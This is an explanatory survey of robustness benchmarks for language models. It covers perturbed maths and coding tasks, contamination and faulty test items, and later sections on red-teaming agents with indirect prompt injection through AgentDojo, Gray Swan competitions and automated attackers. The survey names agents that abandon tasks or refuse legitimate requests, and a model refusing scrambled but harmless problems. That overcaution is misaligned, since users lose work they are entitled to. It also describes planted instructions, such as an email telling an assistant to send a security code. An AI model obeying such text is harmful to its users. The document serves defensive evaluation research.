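Researchers still use the tests themselves. The 2025 survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* lists AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++ among the standard benchmarks. AdvGLUE++ extends AdvGLUE with more items aimed at newer language models. Updating the attacked models this way is a practical answer to the objection, but it has to be repeated as models change.

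*Decomposed Trust* (2025) uses AdvGLUE++ to examine low-rank language models, a compressed form of large ones. It covers sentiment, duplicate questions and inference, with altered sentences from TextBugger, TextFooler and SememePSO. Its measure is the average, over *N* pairs, of

(1 if the original is answered correctly, otherwise 0) − (1 if the altered version is answered correctly, otherwise 0)

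This is a true robustness gap because each altered sentence is paired with its original, unlike in AdvGLUE's 2021 table, where the two columns covered different sentences.

*aiXamine* (2025), a study of a broader safety-testing service, found that larger models generally did better on ordinary prompts but lost much of that advantage on altered ones. DeepSeek Chat had the strongest overall result, averaging 67.18, but its ten scores ranged from 43.10 to 91.36, so the average is a poor guide to any single score.

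Two smaller Qwen models, trained further on reasoning text from DeepSeek, averaged only 7.93 and 7.92. The study suggests that this extra training made them less robust. Another possible explanation is that long reasoning left the scorer without an answer in the format it expected. The larger model scored exactly zero on two of the ten measures and below 4 on six more, much lower than it would have scored by guessing among a few labels. To separate the two explanations, the testers would have to count unreadable answers separately from wrong ones and run the same models on the unaltered prompts.

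## Altering reasoning and coding tasks

Maths problems are easier to alter safely than film reviews because a program can recompute the correct answer after every change. Coding tasks have a similar advantage because tests of a program's behaviour still apply when someone rewords the request. In 2024, language models' accuracy fell sharply on modified tasks of this kind, which many people took as evidence that the models do not really reason.

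Most of that gap has since closed for arithmetic. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (Kutakh, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, on 1,000 grade-school problems, both in their original form and with new names and numbers. The model correctly answered 97.9% of the originals and 96.6% of the modified versions, a gap of 1.3 points. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) scrambled the text of much harder competition problems, and the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 fell by only 3% on average. The gap is larger for coding. When *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) replaced detailed coding requests with the short, casual kind that developers write, seven models' scores fell by 6.4 points on average. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026.

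### One problem, eight versions

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) includes a problem about Oliver, who picks kiwis on three days. The table shows seven changes to a plain version of this problem.

| Change | The problem | Answer | Same difficulty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and double Friday's number on Sunday. How many does he have? | 190 | – |
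| Names | Priya picks plums instead | 190 | Yes |
| Numbers | 37 on Friday and 46 on Saturday | 157 | Yes, if the numbers are about as large as before |
| Wording | Friday's haul was 44 kiwis, Saturday's was 58 and Sunday's was twice Friday's. What is the total? | 190 | Yes, if every fact survives |
| Order of options | The choices 146, 185, 190 and 234 appear in a new order | 190 | Yes |
| Irrelevant information | Five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average | 190 | The sum is the same, but the solver has to see that size doesn't matter |
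| Extra step | Oliver then gives half of them away | 95 | No, slightly harder |
| Different method | On Sunday he picks half of his final total | 204 | No, harder |

The last edit changes only a few words, but the old method no longer works. Sunday's kiwis are now half the total, so the 102 from Friday and Saturday are the other half, and the total is 204. A solver that still doubles 44 gets 190.

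Benchmark designers produce numerical variants in bulk by turning a problem into a template. In the problem about Oliver's kiwis, *x* and *y* replace 44 and 58, and the answer becomes 3*x* + *y*. Some templates need extra conditions. If Oliver shared his kiwis equally among four friends, the total would have to be divisible by four. Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote 100 templates from problems in GSM8K, a popular set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems, and generated 50 variants from each. They confirmed that each template gave the original answer when filled with the original numbers, read ten variants per template, and rechecked any question that fewer than two models had solved.

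Reordering the options in a multiple-choice benchmark would detect a model that has memorised "C" from a leaked answer key or that favours one position. GSM8K's answers are plain numbers, so it has no options to reorder.

### Four reasons a score can fall

A lower score on modified problems has at least four possible causes, and each calls for a different comparison.

| Possible cause | What to compare |
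|---|---|
| Contamination of the originals | The originals with brand-new problems that people find equally hard |
| Sensitivity to wording | The same facts and numbers in two wordings, using problems the model can't have seen |
| Harder variants | The variants with unrelated problems of the same difficulty |
| Faulty items | The official answers with those of people who solved the items independently |

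Contamination raises a model's score on the originals, so a contaminated model should do about as well on variants as on new problems. If the model scores lower on variants because of their wording, it will also change its answers when someone rewords a new problem.

*Fragile Reasoning* (2026) is well designed to isolate the effect of wording. Each of its 677 pairs contains a GSM8K problem and a modified version that either swaps the characters' names or rewrites the numbers in an equivalent form, such as "60 percent" for "60%". A "flip" is a pair in which the model gets the original right and the modified version wrong. Testers should also count pairs in which the model gets only the modified version right, because some answers change by chance. A flip could still come from memorising the original's exact text, since the originals are public.

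### New names, new numbers and new problems

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models from 2024, and 21 of them scored higher on the 100 original problems than the middle of their range of scores on the 50 altered sets. Changing numbers lowered scores more than changing names did, and adding steps lowered them even more. They thought contamination might explain part of the drop, but they also concluded that the models were copying solution steps from their training data instead of reasoning formally.

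The group was also struck that one model's scores on the altered sets varied by more than 12 points, and another's by around 15. Chance could explain most of this variation. If a model has an independent 80% chance of solving each problem, its scores on sets of 100 have a standard deviation of 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 such sets are typically about 18 points apart.

In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) repeated the experiment on 20 of the models, all with public weights. Their statistical model accounted for differences in difficulty between templates and treated the 50 variants of each template as related rather than independent. Only eight models had a statistically significant change in accuracy, even before correcting for the number of models tested.

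The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to match the ranges. To measure this, Długosz and colleagues added up the base-10 logarithms of all the whole numbers in each question. The sum is about 3.4 for 44 and 58, and about 7.4 for 4,400 and 5,800. When they adjusted for this sum, half of the remaining significant results were no longer significant, so part of the apparent failure of reasoning was harder arithmetic. The other models may still have had a gap, because with only 100 original questions, a real drop of a few points could easily fail to reach significance.

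Kutakh's newer result has the same limitation, since the 1,000 pairs also come from 100 templates. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved only the original problem in 18 pairs and only the modified one in five. Having the model write code to solve the problems did not help. It solved only the original in 31 pairs with one method and 25 with another, though the differences between methods were not significant.

Kutakh blames some of these failures on the model translating problems wrongly into code, but at least one problem is ambiguous. Allan has 40 cannolis and twice as much corn, then buys 60 more cannolis and "40 fewer corns than the number of cannolis". He ends up with 200 items if that means 40 fewer than the 60 he just bought, or 240 if it means 40 fewer than the 100 he now has. Both code-writing methods solved the original problem almost every time but failed on 9 of 11 modified versions, possibly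 because the model had seen the expected answer to the original.

The best evidence about contamination comes from entirely new problems. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes GSM1k, a set of 1,205 problems that people wrote in the style of GSM8K without help from language models. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,419 survived a check in which a second person solved the problem without seeing the answer, and 1,375 of those passed a quality review. The researchers then discarded more problems to match the sizes of GSM8K's answers.

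Zhang and colleagues tested whether the two sets were equally hard in several ways:

- People who had to pick the one new problem out of five succeeded 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%.
- In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.36 new problems and 4.07 old ones.
- Two language models from before GSM8K's publication did about equally well on both sets.

These checks made it unlikely that harder problems caused any large drop in scores. The largest drops from GSM8K to GSM1k were about 8%, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that gave a higher probability to the text of GSM8K's test questions tended to have larger drops, which suggests that they had partly memorised the questions. But Phi-2, which dropped by 6%, still solved more than half of the new problems.

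Several little-known models near the top of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard did much worse on the new problems, so independent testing alone had not protected the ranking from contamination.

### Clauses that don't matter

The largest drops in the 2024 GSM-Symbolic study came from adding irrelevant clauses to math problems. One problem asked for a total number of kiwis and mentioned that five were smaller than average. Both OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B subtracted those five and answered 185 instead of 190. With such clauses added, Phi-3-mini's accuracy fell by more than 65%, and GPT-4o's fell from 94.9% to 63.0%.

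*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* describes a March 2026 rerun of the irrelevant-clause test on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released their irrelevant-clause problems, so the rerun used 945 new ones, with clauses written by Claude Opus 4.6. On the full set, accuracy fell by almost the same amount as in 2024. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each clause was actually irrelevant, and only 117 problems passed. On those, the models lost 0 to 2 points, or at most two or three problems, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. A second audit by Claude Opus kept about 36% of the problems, and the drops were again indistinguishable from zero.

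According to the rerun, the models had been making reasonable guesses about ambiguous questions. This is convincing for some items. For example, if a problem about basketball scores adds that three of a player's baskets "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers", the total probably should change.

Other exclusions are harder to defend. The audit rejected clauses about a bag's weight last season and last month's sale price, but accepted one about days off in an earlier month. A careful reader would ignore all three. Because language models did the auditing, they may have removed the clauses that language models misread, which would shrink the gap whether or not the questions were faulty. Having people solve all 945 problems would settle this. On the evidence so far, current models handle clearly irrelevant clauses well, and faulty items account for some unknown share of the original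 drop.

*A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) separates the effect of an irrelevant clause from that of extra length. Adding filler text without digits had no detectable effect on accuracy. Filler that contained a number lowered accuracy by 5.2 points when the model showed its reasoning, and a clause that only seemed relevant lowered it by about twice as much.

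### Edits that call for a new method

In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) took 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a set of American high-school competition questions, and edited each in two ways. The original method still works after the simple edit but not after the hard one. Both edits change as few words as possible and change the answer, so reciting the old answer always fails. Twelve PhD students wrote the edits and checked one another's answers.

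One original problem is to find the probability that three people chosen at random from a round table of ten are sitting in consecutive seats. Of the 120 possible groups of three, 10 are consecutive, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three people speak in a set order, and the second speaker must be sitting next to both the first and the third. Of the 720 ordered choices, 20 meet this condition, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got the hard version wrong in half of 20 attempts, and in about a third of those failures it reduced the problem to the original one and answered 1/12.

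| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

The gap on simple edits was already close to zero for the two strongest models in early 2025. Huang and colleagues contrast this with an earlier study by Srivastava and colleagues, which also varied the numbers in MATH problems and found relative drops of 58% to 80% in older models.

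MetaMath-13B's scores illustrate contamination. The model scored 32.3% on original problems from MATH's training set and 5.2% on originals from the test set. After a simple edit to the problems, it scored between 7% and 8% on both sets. The edits removed its advantage on the training problems and left its performance on the test problems about the same.

The drop on hard edits is more difficult to interpret because the edited problems are harder. A model could lose 16 points without being misled by the original. Huang and colleagues read 20 wrong answers for signs of a memorised method, and estimated that relying on one caused 40% of the errors for o1-mini and 25% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These estimates are rough because they are based on so few answers.

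A better test first showed the model the original problem and its solution, then gave it the same hard version as before. For the larger commercial models, this corrected between 24% and 40% of their errors. But it also made them fail problems they had solved without the example, and these new failures equalled 18% to 40% of the earlier errors. So the familiar version clearly can mislead a model, although an example in the prompt may not have the same effect as a memory from training. All 18 models in the study are now old, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about current ones.

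### The same problem in scrambled text

Golikov and colleagues altered problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, in 13 ways that make the text harder to read without changing the mathematics. Some versions reverse every word, some weave in the text of a second problem, and some write the text back and forth across a grid. A script can undo every change exactly, and the prompt explains the rule wherever the model needs it.

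Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the 2024 problems, Gemini scored 99% when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid, but only 65% when it ran up and down the columns. Some smaller models with public weights lost around half their accuracy.

Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mostly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attempt to get around its rules. A refusal fails a user who needs an answer, but it is not evidence of poor reasoning, so a harness should record refusals separately.

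Only the mathematics is as difficult as before, although the group describes the difficulty as unchanged. A model has to decode the text and then solve the problem within 32,000 tokens (word fragments), and running out counts as a wrong answer. In a separate experiment, the models with public weights got worse at an ordinary problem when they had to solve several others first, so extra work alone can lower accuracy. Asking each model only to write out the decoded problem would show how many of its errors came from misreading.

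### Coding requests in developers' own words

SWE-bench is the best-known source of coding tasks for agents. Each task gives the agent a real GitHub issue (a problem report) and the project's code from before the fix. The agent solves the task if its changes pass hidden tests, which check that the problem is fixed and that everything else still works. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks that people reviewed, and SWE-bench Pro contains longer and harder ones.

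Kim and colleagues compared the issues in both sets with 718 opening requests that developers had typed to coding agents. In 88% of the real requests, the developer stated only the problem, sometimes with minor extras such as a link. Only 7% of the benchmark issues were that sparse. The real requests were mostly casual, whereas 94% of the benchmark issues were formal.

Earlier rewrites of SWE-bench had changed several properties of an issue at once. Kim and colleagues made it possible to change them one at a time. They used a language model to sort every sentence of an issue into types of information, such as the observed failure, the desired behaviour and the steps to reproduce the failure, and then to rewrite the sentences in a casual style. The result was 381 families of tasks, with the same code and the same correct fix throughout each family. The group ran each model three times in the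 same simple agent:

| Model | Original issues | Realistic requests | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.9% | 45.9% | 8.0 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 50.1% | 43.5% | 6.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.7% | 41.6% | 8.0 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 49.1% | 44.0% | 5.1 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 48.4% | 40.7% | 7.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.1% | 36.7% | 5.4 |
| MiniMax M3 | 34.1% | 30.1% | 4.0 |

MiMo V2.5 Pro rises from fourth place to second, overtaking Qwen3.7 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Both led it by at most one point on the original issues, so a small change was enough to reorder them.

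Wording mattered very little. When four of the models received all the original information in a casual style, their average score on bug fixes did not change, and on feature requests it fell by 1.8 points. None of the individual differences was significant. Removing reproduction steps, environment details and other extras from bug reports also made little difference. But removing the description of the desired behaviour lowered scores by 8.0 points on average, and the drop was significant for all four models.

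Most of the 6.4-point gap therefore comes from missing information, which makes the task harder or leaves it open to interpretation. An agent might choose a sensible behaviour that the hidden tests reject. Finding out how often this happens would require reading the failed fixes and judging whether each one was a fair response to the short request. In ordinary use, an agent could ask the developer what they wanted, which this test does not allow.

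### When the standard version is wrong

The original tasks have faults of their own. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks. OpenAI did not choose them at random. They were the tasks that its o3 model failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious faults in 59.4%:

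- In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests demanded details of the solution that the issue never specified. One test imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the issue, so a correct fix that uses another name fails.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One issue describes a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests cover two other bugs as well.
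- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% corresponds to 82 faulty tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. It is not an error rate for the whole benchmark, because a strong model is especially likely to keep failing faulty tasks. A model that solved every other task would score 83.6%, and the best published score at the time was 80.9%, so the benchmark had almost no room left to show real progress.

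OpenAI also found contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one case, its reasoning included a parameter that the tests required but the issue did not clearly specify. The model had learned the parameter's name from the project's later release notes. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns, and all three reproduced parts of some fixes or issues. Given only a task's ID, Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the issue and the exact code change. These examples show that the models had seen some of the tasks, but OpenAI does not say how many or how much this raised their scores.

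OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but later withdrew that recommendation. In its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated review with a final human check marked 200 of Pro's 731 public tasks as broken, while a panel of engineers marked 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. The best score on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% are broken, a model scoring 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Not every such pass is suspicious, because some broken tasks have tests too weak to catch an incomplete fix.

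Weak tests affect SWE-bench Verified too. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) found that a fix can pass all the developers' tests and still be wrong. *SWE-ABS* (2026) looks for such cases by making small changes to the correct fix and checking which altered versions still pass the tests.

These faults can make a robustness gap look smaller or larger than it is. Suppose an agent solves 90% of sound tasks when given the original issues and 80% when given the modified ones. If 30% of all the tasks reject every correct solution, its scores fall to 63% and 56%, and the gap shrinks from 10 points to 7. If the agent has memorised some of the original fixes, the gap may grow. Kim and colleagues drew their tasks from both Verified and Pro, so both effects could be present in their results.

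### Who runs the variants, and who renews the questions

Developers can have their systems scored externally on standard coding tasks. *Kozuchi Agent* (2026), which describes a software-repair agent, reports one result from sb-cli, a cloud system for scoring SWE-bench entries, and another from the public leaderboard for Multi-SWE-bench's Java tasks. Both results are for unmodified tasks.

The modified versions come from one-off studies. Mirzadeh, Huang, Golikov, Kim and their colleagues each chose the models and ran the tests themselves, and none of them describes a service that accepts submissions. A platform could still use some of their material. Mirzadeh and colleagues published their templates, which an operator could use to generate new numbers for every submission. Kim and colleagues released a fixed set of realistic requests, along with software for producing other versions, so a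 SWE-bench platform could run each agent on both the original and the realistic requests and publish the difference in scores.

Regular renewal of tasks is further along, at least for coding. *Live-SWE-agent* (2025) describes SWE-bench-Live and SWE-rebench as using agents to collect new issues and prepare the software needed to test them, which people had largely done by hand for the original SWE-bench. *SWE-rebench* (2025) describes an automated collection process and a leaderboard that the maintainers run themselves. They wanted to avoid tasks that had been public since 2023 and to stop teams from reporting their own scores with different agents, prompts and numbers of attempts.

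For arithmetic, Zhang and colleagues kept GSM1k private and planned to test major new models on it repeatedly. They promised to publish it by June 2025, or sooner if three independently developed open models reached 95%. Publication would let outsiders check the problems, but the set could no longer serve as a hidden test.

New questions protect against contamination only until they end up in training data, and they don't measure robustness on their own. This month's issues may be easier than last month's, and matching GSM1k's difficulty to GSM8K's took several rounds of checks on people and models. An operator could avoid this problem by writing a modified version of each new task before publishing either version. The two scores would then come from the same tasks, and no model could have memorised the originals.

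## Testing assistants and agents against hostile input

A tester can alter an agent's task without changing the user's request, because agents also read emails, web pages and files that other people wrote. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise the day's email, and one message might contain an instruction to send a security code to a stranger. The correct response is still an accurate summary, so this is a modified task, like a photograph with altered pixels. Researchers call the planted instruction an indirect prompt injection. It can work because a language model receives the request and the email as the same kind of text and cannot reliably tell instructions from data.

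Developers test their own models against hostile input, but their results are hard to compare. In 2026, VentureBeat compared the safety documents of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta and found that they used different tests and reported them differently. A public platform can at least test every model on the same scenarios.

### AgentDojo's tasks and measures

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates four settings in which an agent uses tools: an office suite with email and a calendar, the chat program Slack, travel booking and online banking. It contains 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. Pairing every user task with every attacker goal from the same setting gave 629 attacked cases. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) puts the number in AgentDojo above 900.

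The simulated emails, files and web pages contain placeholders where an outsider could plausibly have written something. The harness leaves harmless text there in an ordinary run. To attack the agent, it inserts the hostile instruction in placeholders the agent has to read to do the task, so each modified task differs from its original only in the placeholder text.

The scorer is ordinary code that checks the agent's reply and the state of the simulated accounts, for instance whether money has moved. Debenedetti and colleagues decided against using a language model as the judge because an instruction that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge too.

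They report three rates:

- Success without attack is the share of user tasks the agent completes when nobody interferes.
- Success under attack is the share of attacked cases in which the agent completes the user's task with no harmful side effects.
- The attack success rate is the share of attacked cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.

The last two rates don't have to add up to 100%, because an agent may complete neither the user's task nor the attacker's. The robustness gap is the first rate minus the second.

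When testers run several attacks, they can count a case as a failure if any attack succeeds, as RobustBench does for images. Against OpenAI's GPT-4o, the weakest of four generic attacks succeeded in 3.7% of cases and the strongest in 47.7%. At least one of the four succeeded in 57.6% of cases.

### Safe because the work stopped

Two email assistants might each complete 80 of 100 tasks when nobody attacks them, but differ under attack. One might keep working when it meets a hostile message, while the other abandons the task whenever anything looks suspicious.

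| Outcome in 100 attacked cases | Carries on | Abandons the task |
|---|---|---|
| Completes the user's task and ignores the attacker | 70 | 15 |
| Carries out the attacker's goal | 8 | 1 |
| Does neither | 22 | 84 |
| **Attack success rate** | **8%** | **1%** |
| **Success under attack** | **70%** | **15%** |

If a leaderboard ranked agents only by attack success, the second assistant would come first, even though anyone could disable it by sending a suspicious email.

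Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes PromptGuard, a filter that discards any document it flags, along with the data the agent needed. Under one attack, the filter blocked slightly more injections than a rival defence, but the agent using it completed only 16.19% of users' tasks.

A weak model can look safe for a different reason, as Debenedetti and colleagues' results from 2024 show:

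| Model | Success without attack | Success under attack | Robustness gap | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command-R+ | 25.44% | 25.12% | 0.32 points | 0.95% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 33.86% | 34.66% | −0.80 points | 8.43% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66.61% | 52.46% | 14.15 points | 11.29% |
| GPT-4o | 69.00% | 50.08% | 18.92 points | 47.69% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.22% | 51.19% | 27.03 points | 33.86% |

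Command-R+ carried out the attacker's goal in only about 6 of the 629 cases, and its gap is close to zero. But GPT-4o completed twice as many tasks under attack. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that weak models often fail to carry out the attacker's goal even when the injection works. AgentDojo can run each attacker's goal as an ordinary user request, so testers can check whether the model could achieve it at all.

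Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o performed about equally well on the ordinary tasks, but the attack succeeded four times as often against GPT-4o.

### The 2025 competition

Gray Swan, a security company founded by Carnegie Mellon University researchers, supplies models on its Arena and invites the public to try to make them misbehave. Mądry's group similarly invited people to attack its digit classifier.

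The Arena's largest published competition ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Its sponsors included the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the design. Participants attacked 22 anonymised language models in 44 scenarios, which the organisers released in four weekly waves. Each scenario gave an agent simulated tools and rules to follow, and defined a violation, such as leaking private records or making a forbidden purchase. Depending on the scenario, participants could attack through the chat or through data the agent would read.

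Gray Swan (2025) reported that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempted attacks on the models, of which about 62,000 succeeded. Every model eventually failed in every scenario. Prizes totaled $171,800.

Attacks succeeded in 3.4% of attempts. The competition's paper reports a higher average of 12.7%, with 5.7% for direct attacks and 27.1% for indirect ones, because it divides by user sessions, each of which can contain many attempts. A success rate from such a competition is ambiguous unless its denominator is given.

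### Later rounds and automated attackers

Gray Swan followed this with a recurring competition on indirect injections alone. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), rounds took place in the last quarter of 2025, the first quarter of 2026, and April, June, July and August 2026. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes what appears to be the earliest round. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 by attacking 13 models. The 41 scenarios included 18 for agents with various tools, 15 for coding agents and eight for agents that operate a computer through its screen.

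Each scenario starts partway through a conversation, and the participant fills in one piece of outside text, such as an email or a comment in a code file. The agent then takes a single turn, in which it can use several tools. After removing exact duplicates, Dziemian and colleagues counted 271,588 attempts and 8,648 successes. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

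Later in 2026, Gray Swan opened a three-week bounty on finished products, including the software that companies build around their models. On 1 December, Gray Swan (2026) launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public site with 17 benchmarks, including one for indirect prompt injections and one for agents that exploit the scorer.

Programs can also act as the attackers. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) describes GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models. GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.1 in a copy of the Arena's scenarios and succeeded in 84% of those it had not trained on, while people had succeeded in only a small share of them. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal, so public platforms cannot use it.

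Gray Swan has commercial ties to the companies whose models it ranks. Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* reports that leading AI companies buy Gray Swan's services, that it trains its security products on Arena attacks, and that co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Gray Swan says it pays for the tracker's evaluations itself, keeps editorial control and publishes the results for others to examine. These are sensible precautions, but evaluations by an organisation that doesn't sell to the companies would be more convincing.

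### How judges confirm a success

In 2025, automated judges ruled first, and participants could appeal to experts at the UK institute and its American counterpart. A later competition by Dziemian and colleagues used two judges. A program checked whether the agent had taken the exact harmful action. A language model then scored the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, and each score had to be above 7. One criterion was always whether the reply hid what had happened, because users often read only that reply. The language model never saw the attacker's text, which made it harder to hijack. Most scenarios required both judges, but seven used only the program and two used only the language model.

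The concealment rule lowers the published rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those passed the second judge, which gives the published 8.5%. Only 23.7% of Claude Opus 4.5's harmful actions passed the second judge, so its published 0.5% implies harmful actions in roughly 2% of attempts. Gemini's rate is 17 times Claude's with the concealment rule but only about eight times without it. The comparison without the rule is more relevant to someone worried about deleted files.

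Language models also respond differently from one run to the next, and the competition judged each attack on a single run. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same models, many failed. OpenAI's bounty programme accepts an attack only if the hijacked agent misbehaves at least half the time, according to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026). A bounty needs faults that engineers can reproduce, but a leaderboard could run each attack several times and publish the average.

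### Prizes and deadlines

The 2025 competition paid for the total number of successful attacks, for speed and for being the first to break a model. Gray Swan also promised the ten people with the most successes a fast track to job interviews at the company and at the UK institute. Paying per success encourages people to reuse an attack that works, with small changes, on as many models and scenarios as possible.

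Dziemian and colleagues found signs of this in the later competition. One participant contributed 63 nearly identical successful attacks that covered 21 scenarios and nine models. The organisers removed only exact copies, so all 63 counted. Automated tools can also produce repetitive attacks. In the study Help Net Security covered, one tool found 7,132 working attacks on a small model and another found 4,282. After researchers retrained the model on each collection, it failed at most 19 of 40 difficult test cases with the larger collection and 11 with the smaller. The researchers suspect that much of the larger collection was the same few attacks reworded.

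Prizes can also offset a test's bias toward agents that refuse too many requests. In 2025, Gray Swan set aside $10,000 for people who found agents refusing legitimate requests, which discourages developers from making agents safe but useless. Another $5,000 went to newcomers, with $100 each for the first 50 to succeed. The newcomer prizes widen the pool of attackers but also change its average skill.

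Deadlines most affect the results of models that join late. OpenAI's o3 entered the 2025 competition near the end, when participants already had attacks that worked on other models, and the organisers warned that this may have inflated the rate of successful attacks against it. A longer competition would probably produce more successful attacks against every model, because in the later competition successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts throughout, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

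### Why an attack count is not a failure rate

Participants in the later competition could try an attack and see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit the attempt for judging. They submitted 67,634 of their 271,588 attempts, and 8,648 succeeded. That is 12.8% of the judged attempts and 3.2% of all attempts, but the 3.2% figure counts every unsubmitted attempt as a failure, whatever the agent did.

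The attack success rate is much higher when measured by scenario than by attempt. Claude Opus 4.5 resisted 99.5% of attempts, but participants broke it at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's safety tests, describes a test in which an automated attacker from Gray Swan made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. Only 0.56% of the attempts succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 13 of the scenarios.

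A single attempt is also a poor basis for predicting what a persistent attacker could do. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. Measured rates are lower. The first row below comes from an older Gray Swan benchmark covered in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the others from Anthropic's system card.

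| Model | One attempt | Several attempts, measured | Several attempts, by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% in 100 attempts | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% in 15 attempts | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% in 15 attempts | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% in 15 attempts | 3% |

The likely reason is that some scenarios are easy to break and others are very hard, so an attacker who has failed ten times is probably facing a hard one. Platforms should therefore measure the rate for many attempts directly.

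These figures do not give the chance that an agent fails in ordinary use, where most of what it reads is harmless. If 0.1% of emails were hostile and each of those had a 0.5% chance of success, an assistant would be hijacked about once in 200,000 emails. If 10% were hostile, it would be hijacked about once in 2,000.

Participants also had the unusual advantages of being able to read the conversation up to that point and knowing exactly which action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on the vulnerability of an agent that takes a single turn. The bound holds for attackers of similar skill who know less, but GPT-Red's results suggest that a stronger attacker could do much better than the participants did.

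### Scale's thousand prompts

Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations, instead tested chat models with a fixed private set of prompts. Its *Adversarial Robustness* describes 1,000 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers on topics such as illegal activity, hate speech and self-harm. Ten full-time specialists wrote them, and a colleague who had not seen any model's responses chose which to keep. The specialists wrote 91.5% of the prompts without targeting a particular model, so the set should favour or penalise individual models less than one built from successful attacks. However, they had trained most with three models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. Scale acknowledged that this could have helped or hurt those models.

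The leaderboard ranked models by how many of their responses Scale classed as highly harmful, with the fewest first. Milder violations appeared beside the ranking but did not affect it. Scale deprecated the leaderboard in January 2025.

Giving every model the same prompts avoids the uneven effort of an open competition and lets an operator test a new model without organising another contest. But Scale's prompts have no ordinary counterparts, so they can't be used to measure a robustness gap. A model that refused every request would also have ranked first, because it would have had no violations.

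### Why fixed sets age

*Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), explains that real attackers keep finding new methods and tailoring them to particular targets. A fixed set of test attacks contains only the methods its creators knew. Developers also train their models against known attacks, so scores on the set can improve while the models remain vulnerable to new attacks.

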